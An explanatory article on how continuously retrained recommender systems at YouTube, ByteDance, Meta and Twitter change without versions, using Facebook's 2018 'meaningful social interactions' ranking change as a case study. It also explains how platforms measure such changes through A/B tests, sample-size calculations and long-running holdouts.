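# Continuously retrained recommender systems and the monitoring of AI models that change without new versions

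## What does it mean to retrain a ranking system continuously?

A ranking system, or recommender system, is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and orders the items accordingly. Ranking systems determine what appears in Facebook's Feed, on YouTube's home page and in TikTok's For You feed. The companies that run these systems retrain their models continuously, meaning that they keep updating a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, on new user data while the model is in use. The time between updates ranges from minutes to days.

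Safety testing mostly assumes a finished product. A regulator examines a drug or a type of car, and the factory then makes copies of it. A feed has no such fixed version, and the same user can get a different feed on Friday than on Monday without any announcement. This makes it hard for outsiders, and often for the company itself, to establish whether a harm is new, growing or already gone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, present a related difficulty because their providers also change them between named releases.

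### From a request to a feed

When a user opens an app, the platform has a fraction of a second to pick a few items from an enormous stock. YouTube holds about 20 billion videos and gains millions more every day, according to the conference talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (Tandon, 2025). Running a large model over all of them at every visit would take far too much computation, so platforms work in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described two stages, in which one model generates candidates and another ranks them. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Drori and colleagues, 2023) studied a later YouTube system, in which several algorithms retrieve a few hundred candidate videos and a heavier ranking model scores only those. Instagram adds a round of ranking that takes less computation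 between the two stages.

The ranking model makes a separate prediction for each way a user might respond to an item. Meta, which owns Instagram, gives the examples of predicting how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or follow the account that posted it. YouTube's model bases these predictions on hundreds or thousands of input signals, and the user's recent viewing is among the most important.

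Those predictions then have to become one ordering. The usual device is a value formula, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response (or a predicted quantity, such as minutes watched), and each w is the value that the platform puts on that response. The w values are called "weights", but people choose them, unlike the far more numerous weights inside the model, which are set by training. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) describes the objectives of a video ranking system as competing, so any setting of the formula favours some of them at the expense of others.

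*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the YouTube Music homepage applies a final set of rules before the user sees the list. The rules spread the list across artists and push down items that have already been shown too often.

### Four sources of change

Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected engagement, counting a like as 1 and a comment as 5. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment from a given user, and post B has a 4% chance of each. B comes first because it scores 0.24 to A's 0.15. Any one of four events can reverse this order.

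| What happens | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.24 | B |
| Retraining halves B's predicted chance of a comment, to 2% | 0.15 | 0.14 | A |
| Staff cut the value of a comment from 5 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | A |
| A new rule halves B's final score | 0.15 | 0.12 | A |
| B's author deletes the post | 0.15 | none | A |

The user who now sees A on top cannot tell which of these four occurred. The distinction matters to anyone trying to trace a harm, because the four differ in how often they happen and in who, if anyone, decides on them.

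#### The model's weights

Engineers set the schedule and the window of data, and the training loop then updates the model without anyone approving each update. The fastest published schedules come from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a model made up of embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for every user and every item, and a neural network that all users share. ByteDance sends the changed rows to the live system every few minutes. It updates the shared network only once a day, preferably when traffic is lowest, because the network changes more slowly. At any moment, the live model therefore combines rows a few minutes old with a network that may date from the previous night. The product named in the paper is BytePlus Recommend, not TikTok's own feed, so we can't infer TikTok's exact schedule from it.

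Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that training changed more than 10% of the embedding tables in a production system at ByteDance within ten minutes. When they served a model without updates on a large ByteDance dataset, its accuracy fell quickly, then recovered sharply after an update.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of faster updating. They took seven days of public advertising data, trained a model on the first five, and then replayed the last two while refreshing the served model at different intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one (50% is guessing). Refreshing every five hours gave 79.66%, every hour 79.78% and every half hour 79.80%, against roughly 79.4% for a model that was never refreshed.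 These gains are small, and most of the improvement came with the slowest schedule. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, however, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18% on each of seven days. The paper does not explain why the live gains were so much larger. Both ByteDance papers also promote a system for faster updating. Still, there is clear commercial pressure to shorten the intervals.

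YouTube's published figures are less precise. Tandon says YouTube retrains its newest recommender, which Google builds from its Gemini language model, "on the order of days and hours", compared with perhaps once every three to six months for the main training of Gemini itself. He explains that a new Taylor Swift video has to reach viewers within minutes or hours, while a chatbot that has missed a new slang word can still answer nearly every question. The YouTube Music ranker trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs, and Ranganathan and colleagues say only that its engineers release a new one on a regular cadence.

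Continuous training has no end point. Tang and colleagues train their ranking model on data ordered from old to new, using a moving window, and write that such a model "will never converge" because it must keep adapting to changes in the data's distribution. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Gemini-based recommender, also says that continuous training in production has no set stopping step. Its model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, compared with several billion for the older model it competes with.

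The loop can also go wrong without anyone making a decision. Tang and colleagues saw training runs in which the model's error suddenly shot up and its AUC dropped to 50%, meaning it ranked at random. Some episodes were so brief that engineers could hardly detect them without slowing training to check.

#### The value formula

People decide how a ranking system weights its predictions. Meta cites engineers "adjusting weights for a given prediction" as an example of the constant experimentation on Instagram, but gives no schedule for these adjustments. Company strategy can also prompt a revision, as when Facebook rebuilt its News Feed ranking around interactions between people in 2018.

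However, engineers can also express their judgement of value outside the final formula. In PLUM, they assign a handcrafted reward to each click in the logs and use it to choose which clicks the model trains on. If they revised that reward, the change would affect users through retraining, but someone monitoring only the final formula would not see it.

#### Rules and features around the model

Product and engineering teams add boosts, demotions, new input signals and new prediction tasks whenever an experiment looks promising, often with unintended effects. Ranganathan and colleagues tested a simple change, a bonus on the score of newly released music, in a two-week A/B test, which compares a random group of users who get a change with a group who do not. For the first few days users saw many more new releases. Then the number fell sharply to its old level, and over the whole test engagement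 with new releases did not measurably rise. Other parts of the system had counteracted the bonus. Demotions for overexposed items reacted first. The ranker also partly undid the bonus after learning from the extra showings that users mostly ignored the new releases. The experiment does not separate these two effects, so it does not show how much of the reversal was due to retraining.

In the same study, the engineers also added a component that estimates how uncertain the model is about each item, but ignored its output when ranking. This change would have been logged as harmless, yet engagement with day-old releases rose by 5.3%. Ranganathan and colleagues offer three possible mechanisms, all involving how an extra training task disturbs the shared parts of the model, but say they cannot yet tell which is right.

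#### Posts and users

The platform doesn't decide what people upload or what interests them, and both change by the minute. Engineers call the resulting shift in the data concept drift. It would change a feed even if every weight, formula and rule stayed fixed. The ranking also contributes to the drift, because items that rank high get shown and collect clicks, and the next round of training learns from those clicks. Part of what looks like a change in public taste is therefore a result of the system's own earlier rankings, and the logs alone are not enough to determine how large that part is.

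### Why there is no version number

Software makers usually track changes with version numbers, but this fails for Instagram, which runs more than 1,000 machine learning models, according to Meta. Separate models rank the Feed, Stories, short videos, comments and suggestions of people to tag, and decide which notifications are important. Each of these surfaces has several stages of ranking. Many of the models are experiments that serve a small share of traffic, so two people who open the app at the same time may get results from different models. Better launch tools increased launches from a few a week to more than ten.

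For some time, Meta had no full list of its live models. Teams kept separate records or none, and an on-call engineer who received an alert had to ask the model's owner what it did and how much it mattered. Meta then built a registry that records each model's purpose and importance. It also defined a measure of model health from two statistics. Calibration compares a model's predicted click rate with the actual rate. Normalized entropy measures how well the model separates items that users act on from items they ignore. Meta credits the choice of these statistics to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), an early public account of click prediction. The registry marks a whole model as unstable if any one of its predictions leaves its normal range.

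Meta says faults in quality "went unnoticed" before this, and teams afterwards found problems that had been hidden. But the measure covers only accuracy, so a model that correctly predicts an angry comment under an inflammatory post counts as healthy.

A version is a state of a system, such as Gemini 1.5, that its maker has distinguished from earlier ones, usually by naming it. YouTube built a recommender from Gemini 1.5 and kept training the recommender on each day's viewing. That recommender is not a version, and its users have no name for its current state.

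A snapshot is a fixed copy of a model. ByteDance takes a daily snapshot of one of its Monolith models so that it can restore lost parts after a machine fails. Liu and colleagues estimate that a system with 15 million daily users and 1,000 servers would lose a day of learning about some 15,000 users every ten days, which they consider acceptable. Language-model providers use "snapshot" to mean a copy that they also promise to serve unchanged under one name.

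A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that its operator does not tell users about. YouTube's introduction of Gemini into its recommendations is an example, and Tandon observes that viewers cannot tell whether the model influenced what they see. Drift is change in a system's behaviour over time, whatever its cause. For example, new releases on YouTube Music surged and then fell back while the rule that promoted them stayed in force.

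A tester can run repeated, controlled tests on a saved copy of the model, but within days, or within minutes at ByteDance's pace, that copy is no longer what users get. Rebuilding a past state also takes a lot of computation. *DIET* (2026), a paper on condensing the training data of recommender models, describes systems in which each state inherits its weights from the one before, so a fair trial of a new design usually means retraining on huge historical logs. The live system is the one that affects people, but no test of it can be repeated under the same conditions, and even its operator can misread a result. Ranganathan and colleagues concluded that the first day's effect of their bonus did not predict how much of it would last.

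## What did Facebook's 2018 ranking change do, and who noticed?

In January 2018 Facebook changed the value formula of its News Feed so that posts likely to start conversations would rank higher and posts that people merely watched would rank lower. Outsiders seldom learn the numbers in such a formula or what the company's analysts think of its effects. They learned both in this case because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to US securities regulators and Congress, and journalists published parts of them in 2021.

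### The problem Facebook was trying to solve

Likes, comments and reshares all fell during 2017. The posts people wrote about their own lives, which Facebook called "original broadcast" posts, continued a years-long decline. Hagey and Horwitz write in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, that Facebook's teams studied the fall but never established its cause. The teams suspected that video and other professional material was partly responsible, and they feared that users would eventually stop coming.

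Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a different reason in public. He cited research showing that passively watching content was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to go down. The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video. But success has to be measured differently for each. A company has to ask people whether they feel better, while it can see a recovery in commenting in its logs within days.

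### How the points worked

Facebook's News Feed team adopted "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, as its goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. According to Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also examined experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore favoured interactions that encouraged people to post again. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the note describing this work did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

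These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for the RSVP, which they put at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

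Facebook used MSI both to measure success, by counting the interactions that took place, and to rank posts, by predicting which would produce them. In the count, a post with 200 likes scores 200. A post with 20 likes, 10 reactions and 8 long comments scores 20 + 50 + 240 = 310, although at most 38 people responded to it. The comments supply over three quarters of that total, and they count the same whether they insult the author or congratulate her. The closeness figure can reverse the order. If the first post's likes come from friends, who count in full, and all the responses to the second post come from strangers, the second post's score drops to 93.

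Before launch, Facebook tested three versions of the change, differing in strength, on a subset of users. Such a test can show how readers respond to a new ranking but not how publishers and politicians will, because they have no reason to adapt to a change that reaches only a few of their readers.

### Launch and first results

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change on 11 January 2018 and wrote that the updates would arrive over the next few months, so the old feed did not end on a single day. On 19 January, a second major update raised news from publications that users rated as trustworthy, as Mosseri (2018) explained in *News Feed FYI*. A comparison of the News Feed before and after January 2018 therefore includes the effects of both updates.

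By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that credits MSI with increasing likes and comments between users, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, agree that MSI increased daily users, but they report that it slowed a fall in comments rather than raising them, and that time spent on the platform dropped. The two accounts may use different measures of time or different comparisons.

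In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing its number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a more balanced mix of MSI and recommended video. The company detected the loss of users within about three months of the change and had a correction in place within nine, but it took much longer to deal with harm to what people read.

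### The warnings

In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. This was an early sign of trouble, but an analyst cannot tell from a falling rating which posts are responsible.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, gave a more specific diagnosis in an email to a senior Facebook official that autumn. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had been a long one between friends, the comments alone would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to find an audience, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure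 to make bad content. He had a motive to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's analysts thought the complaint was worth checking.

"Does Facebook reward outrage?", an internal memo from November 2018, reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, because a shocking story could produce both. The memo still identified the incentive correctly, because publishers earn money from the clicks either way.

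The first systematic evidence from outside came from NewsWhip, a company that tracks activity on social media. Nieman Lab (2019) summarised its findings in *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change*, published on 15 March. Engagement in the first months of 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. "Angry" was the top reaction to political content, and divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns had risen. NewsWhip could count public responses but could not see Facebook's ranking formula, and Nieman Lab cautioned that the same stories might have risen anyway.

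A note by two Facebook researchers, dated 1 April 2019, contains the most troubling evidence, because it concerns people changing what they posted. European political parties had told the researchers that the new ranking punished positive posts and posts about policy. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement and that they felt trapped. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that chose to campaign negatively may prefer to blame the ranking. But the Polish party's estimate also reflects badly on the party, which makes it somewhat more credible.

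Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in 15 months. That evidence is weaker because the period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

### The downstream term and the refusal to remove it

Facebook's researchers traced much of the trouble to reshared posts, among which they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

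Later, data scientists concentrated on a term in the ranking called "downstream MSI". To the usual predictions about the viewer, this term added one about other people: how likely they were to share or comment on the post as it passed along a chain of reshares. In outline:

score = points expected from this viewer + points expected further down the chain

A viewer with only a mild interest in a rumour could still find it near the top of her feed because the model predicted that strangers would argue about it. This gave posts that spread an advantage beyond the five or thirty points for each reshare.

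In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook made the change for those two categories. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an index of documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists the internal announcement as "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". A fix limited to these categories works only on posts that Facebook's software correctly classifies as civic or health content, and a false rumour about a local crime might fall into neither.

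Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an internal memo of April 2020, Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could "go broad", and that the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The quotations come from her account of the meeting and may not be his exact words.

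If her account is accurate, the condition was close to impossible to meet, because Facebook was using MSI to judge a correction to MSI. The downstream term was meant to increase comments and reshares, which MSI counted, so removing it would probably have lowered MSI even if every lost interaction had been a quarrel over a false story.

Facebook's demotions, the penalties it applied to posts it considered harmful, also failed for some posts without anyone noticing. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, describes how a data scientist discovered in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score, a common penalty, left the post at the top of the feed.

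### The angry reaction

The reaction emojis predate MSI, and Facebook had counted each as five likes since 2017. That year it told the news site Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes". One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. During 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions to four likes.

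In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, low-quality political news and false claims about politics and health. That April Facebook introduced a demotion for posts that attracted a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents how or where it was used. By July employees were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers rejected worldwide versions of the proposal at the last minute. One employee later explained that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. Others had argued that anger was a core human emotion and that protest movements might depend on it.

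In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. Then, in September, it reduced the angry reaction to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. Metz found an internal post of 15 September that scheduled the changes for about 1 October, and a July planning document in which staff discussed with the communications team whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The same revision stopped counting single-character comments, such as a full stop, which had been worth 15 likes each.

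Facebook hesitated for over a year before making the cut. Afterward, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" was used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry" and so did far more to promote posts. A 2020 document supports this, listing 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. At the original five points, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. But ranking compares one post with another, so angry reactions can still decide the order among posts that attract many of them. The Cato argument works better as a warning against overestimating the effect of setting the angry weight to zero. In the example above, if all ten reactions were angry,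 that change would reduce the second post's score from 310 to 260, and it would still beat the post with 200 likes.

### How long detection and correction took

| Event | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook finds a loss of Android users in India | April 2018 | 3 |
| User surveys show dissatisfaction with feeds | Summer 2018 | 5 to 8 |
| Peretti's email | Autumn 2018 | 8 to 11 |
| Memo on outrage and clicks | November 2018 | 10 |
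| NewsWhip's findings | March 2019 | 14 |
| Note on European parties | 1 April 2019 | 15 |
| Removal of the downstream term for civic and health posts | Spring 2020 | 26 to 28 |
| Angry reaction set to zero | September 2020 | 32 |
| Wall Street Journal report | Mid-September 2021 | 44 |

The first substantial fix came about a year and a half after Peretti's email. If the angry-reaction demotion of April 2019 counts as the first fix, the gap was about six months, but nobody outside Facebook knows what that tool did. The first warning came before Peretti's email if the employee's remark about controversial posts counts, but that remark has no published date.

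The public could see NewsWhip's figures after 14 months. It did not learn what Facebook's own staff had found until the Journal published its report, which Political Wire summarised on 15 September 2021 in *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*. The Journal reported that a reaction emoji earned five points. Six weeks later, the Post reported the internal debate over the angry emoji and the cut in its weight to zero, which had happened a year earlier.

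### Facebook's defence

Facebook disputed the Journal's account of its motives and of the change's effects. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the change was meant to favour posts that inspire conversation between family and friends, and that research showed such engagement was better for people's well-being than the alternative (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Asked about political division, Facebook answered, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." It said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

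A Facebook spokeswoman also told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said the change was based on significant internal and external research and that the company kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to find and limit those exploits.

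Clegg (2021), writing as Facebook's vice president of global affairs, responded to the Journal's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research and accused the Journal of selecting quotations that made complex questions look simple. He wrote that some of the ideas researchers raise are worth pursuing, while others have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research.

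Facebook could also point out that it had removed the downstream term for civic and health content and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said it did this because the downsides of engagement measures for such content outweighed the benefits.

Some of this is persuasive. Nobody has shown that MSI caused America's divisions, and the trend in those divisions does predate it. But the narrower internal complaint was that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and led publishers and parties to produce more of them. A long-term trend in American politics doesn't rebut that, and it has little bearing on Poland or Spain. Clegg is right that selective documents can mislead, but Facebook could have responded by publishing the rest. His point about trade-offs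 applies better to the decision on the downstream term than to the one on the angry reaction, where the expected downside did not appear once someone tried the change.

### What independent estimates add

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah have since looked for the effect outside the company's experiments. Their peer-reviewed study, *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (2022), compared posts by local Republican and Democratic parties on Facebook and Twitter from January 2016 to August 2021. In autumn 2018, engagement with the Republican pages rose sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. According to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022), users shared local Republican parties' posts about 1.7 million times in the first half of 2019, twice as often as those of local Democrats, although the Democrats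 posted more.

The Twitter comparison helps rule out causes that would have acted on both platforms, such as a general surge of Republican enthusiasm. But the jump came about eight months after the announcement and close to the midterm elections, which makes it harder to attribute to the ranking change. Meta called the finding "implausible" in a statement that Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). Meta argued that MSI had reduced public content, including posts by political parties, and that the trend coincided with a divisive election. Reuning accepted that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

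Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, offer both a mechanism and an estimate. In their model a click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and a click followed by a like or reshare adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight that the platform gives to such responses. Users further from the political centre are more likely to respond. The clicks that posts of a given political position receive are then roughly proportional to:

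(number of such posts) × (1 + η × share of clickers who respond)

Suppose there are equal numbers of moderate and extreme posts, and that 2% of clickers respond to the moderate ones and 10% to the extreme ones. With η at 0, both kinds get the same number of clicks. With η at 30, the factors are 1.6 and 4.0, so extreme posts get two and a half times as many clicks even though no one's opinions have changed.

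They used surveys to estimate whether the attitudes of people more exposed to Facebook changed more after the update than those of people less exposed. In Italy they compared people who formed their opinions through the internet with those who did not, and in the United States they compared Facebook users with non-users. They conclude that MSI contributed to more extreme ideology and greater hostility between political camps. This is the strongest published case for an effect on users' attitudes, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Italy's general election in March 2018 may have affected people who followed politics online differently from people who did not, and using the internet for news is only a rough stand-in for using Facebook.

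Two further studies use a dataset released by Facebook of monthly counts of views, clicks and shares for links, broken down by users' estimated politics. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found that people with stronger political leanings were the most likely to comment, like and react angrily, which is what the model assumes. In 2018, engagement began to rise, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened moderately, and low-quality sources increased. The gap and the low-quality sources then declined gradually until early 2020.

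When Facebook reduced the weight of reshares in 2020, engagement fell, but the gap widened again, by more than in 2018, and low-quality news rebounded to about 30% of clicks. This makes it harder to blame heavier weights for the 2018 pattern, since lighter weights came with the same result. The pandemic, which began at the same time, is an obvious alternative explanation for the 2020 pattern. The researchers say they cannot establish a direct causal link, according to the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Fake news and polarization on Facebook*.

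In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Shaw (2025) measured how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. The tendency of shared links to reach like-minded users rose by 117% at the time of the update. Users also became more likely to reshare news that matched their politics when they saw it, and among 35 large outlets, the less reliable ones gained relative to the more reliable. The abrupt change fits the lower multipliers for strangers. Shaw accounts for the trusted-sources update, which came in the same month, but the overlap still limits how precisely the effect on unreliable news can be attributed to MSI.

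*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook often introduces ranking changes gradually, and usually during major events such as elections or the pandemic.

The studies also differ on whether the change affected what people believed or only what they did. Germano and colleagues find more extreme attitudes. Shaw's explanation is that people share partisan news more freely when they expect a friendly audience, which does not require any change in beliefs. This fits better with an experiment during the 2020 US election, in which removing reshares reduced news from untrustworthy sources but did not significantly change political attitudes (Fortune, 2023). But that experiment altered only some users' feeds for a limited time, while everyone else, including publishers and parties, carried on as before. The change that parties in Poland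 and Spain described had reached all their voters for over a year.

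## How do platforms measure changes that never stop?

Facebook judged its 2018 ranking change with methods that most large platforms use. Engineers run an A/B test before a launch. Afterwards they may keep a holdout, a random group of users who go without one or more changes for months or years. Safety teams estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to a given kind of harmful content, and researchers survey users. A/B tests and holdouts can show that a change caused a difference, because users are assigned at random. Prevalence figures and surveys describe what people see and how they feel about it, but they can identify a cause only when staff compare them between randomised groups.

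### The test before launch

When an A/B test ends, engineers compare each metric between users who got the new ranking and users who kept the old one, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. *Evaluating Recommender Systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a review for the British regulator Ofcom, reports that a typical large platform watches dozens or hundreds of metrics. If a test pushes any of them past a preset threshold, a person may have to review the change.

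*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The companies care about use and revenue over quarters and years, so their analysts extrapolate from these short tests. The paper adds that chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

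Extrapolating from a short test usually gets the direction right. In 95% of 200 tests that Netflix compared, the decision it would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months. But the workshop's participants said the direction reverses more often for changes to content quality, which matter most for harm. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change.

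The size of an effect is harder to extrapolate than its direction. On social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test will show little more than a quarter of it. Short tests also over-represent heavy users and leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test.

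### Small harms that add up

A test can also miss a harm because each launch adds so little of it. Analysts choose the size of a test with a rule of thumb that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) explain in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

Here n is the number of users in each group, the variance measures how much users differ on the metric, and the difference is the smallest effect the analysts want to find. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

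Suppose 1% of users see a harmful kind of post in a given week, and the platform makes 200 launches, each of which raises that share by 0.1% of its current value. One launch moves the share from 1% to 1.001%, which is ten more people in every million. Together, the 200 launches multiply the share by 1.001²⁰⁰, or about 1.22, which is 2,200 more people in every million. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), here 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Detecting the effect of a single launch therefore takes 16 × 0.0099 / 0.00001², or about 1.6 billion users per group. Detecting the total effect takes 16 × 0.0099 / 0.0022², or about 33,000 per group.

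| Increase in exposure | Share of users who see the content | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one launch) | 1.001% | 1.6 billion |
| 1% | 1.01% | 16 million |
| 5% | 1.05% | 630,000 |
| 22% (all 200 launches) | 1.22% | 33,000 |

The two groups for a single launch would together need about two-fifths of the world's population. If the platform instead tested each launch with a million users per group, and all 200 launches were harmless, about five tests would still show a significant increase by chance. With the harm present, about six would be expected to show one, so an analyst would learn almost nothing from counting the alarms.

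For simplicity, the example gives each user one yes-or-no exposure. Real users see many posts, and views by the same person resemble one another, so a formula that treats them as independent underestimates how many users are needed. In one test that Zhou and colleagues describe, the standard formula gave a test length of one week, while their corrected version gave four.

The example also assumes that every launch pushes in the same direction. In practice, some would lower exposure and cancel out others, though a team that launches whatever raises engagement may push fairly consistently one way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants at an earlier workshop said their measures of content quality fell as predicted engagement rose.

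### Keeping some users off the changes

A holdout is designed to detect the 22%. Staff withhold the launches from a random group of users, release them to everyone else and compare the two groups later. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms set goals for teams this way, typically over 6 to 12 months, while a launch test runs for one or two weeks. The holdout in the example would need only 33,000 users and a comparison group of the same size. But it would measure only the total effect, leaving staff with 200 launches that could be responsible.

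Twitter kept the best-known holdout. When it began ranking its home timeline by predicted relevance in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 that group included nearly two million accounts active each day. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared it with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. For any set of tweets they calculated:

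amplification = (share of ranked group reached / share of chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 10% of the chronological group and 25% of the ranked group, their amplification is 150%. Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from 1 April to 15 August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

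Two other results complicate this finding. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief. Huszár and colleagues also found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. They explain that a party's total reach also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap, so parties can differ in amplification even if their typical members do not.

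The study measures the effect of having a ranking at all during four and a half months of 2020. It can't show whether the bias was growing, because it covers only one period and Twitter kept changing the ranking. Twitter could have checked by recalculating the same ratio every month with the same two groups, which is why a standing holdout is useful for a system without versions. Users in the ranked group could also switch ranking off, which blurred the comparison.

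A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either. Howard and colleagues observe that it favours people who post often and people in nearby time zones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bandy and Lazovich's 2022 analysis of the same Twitter holdout, in which the chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, but the share that were "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. If both figures apply to the same users, the chronological group saw about a third fewer such tweets in total, so ranking lowered their share but raised their number.

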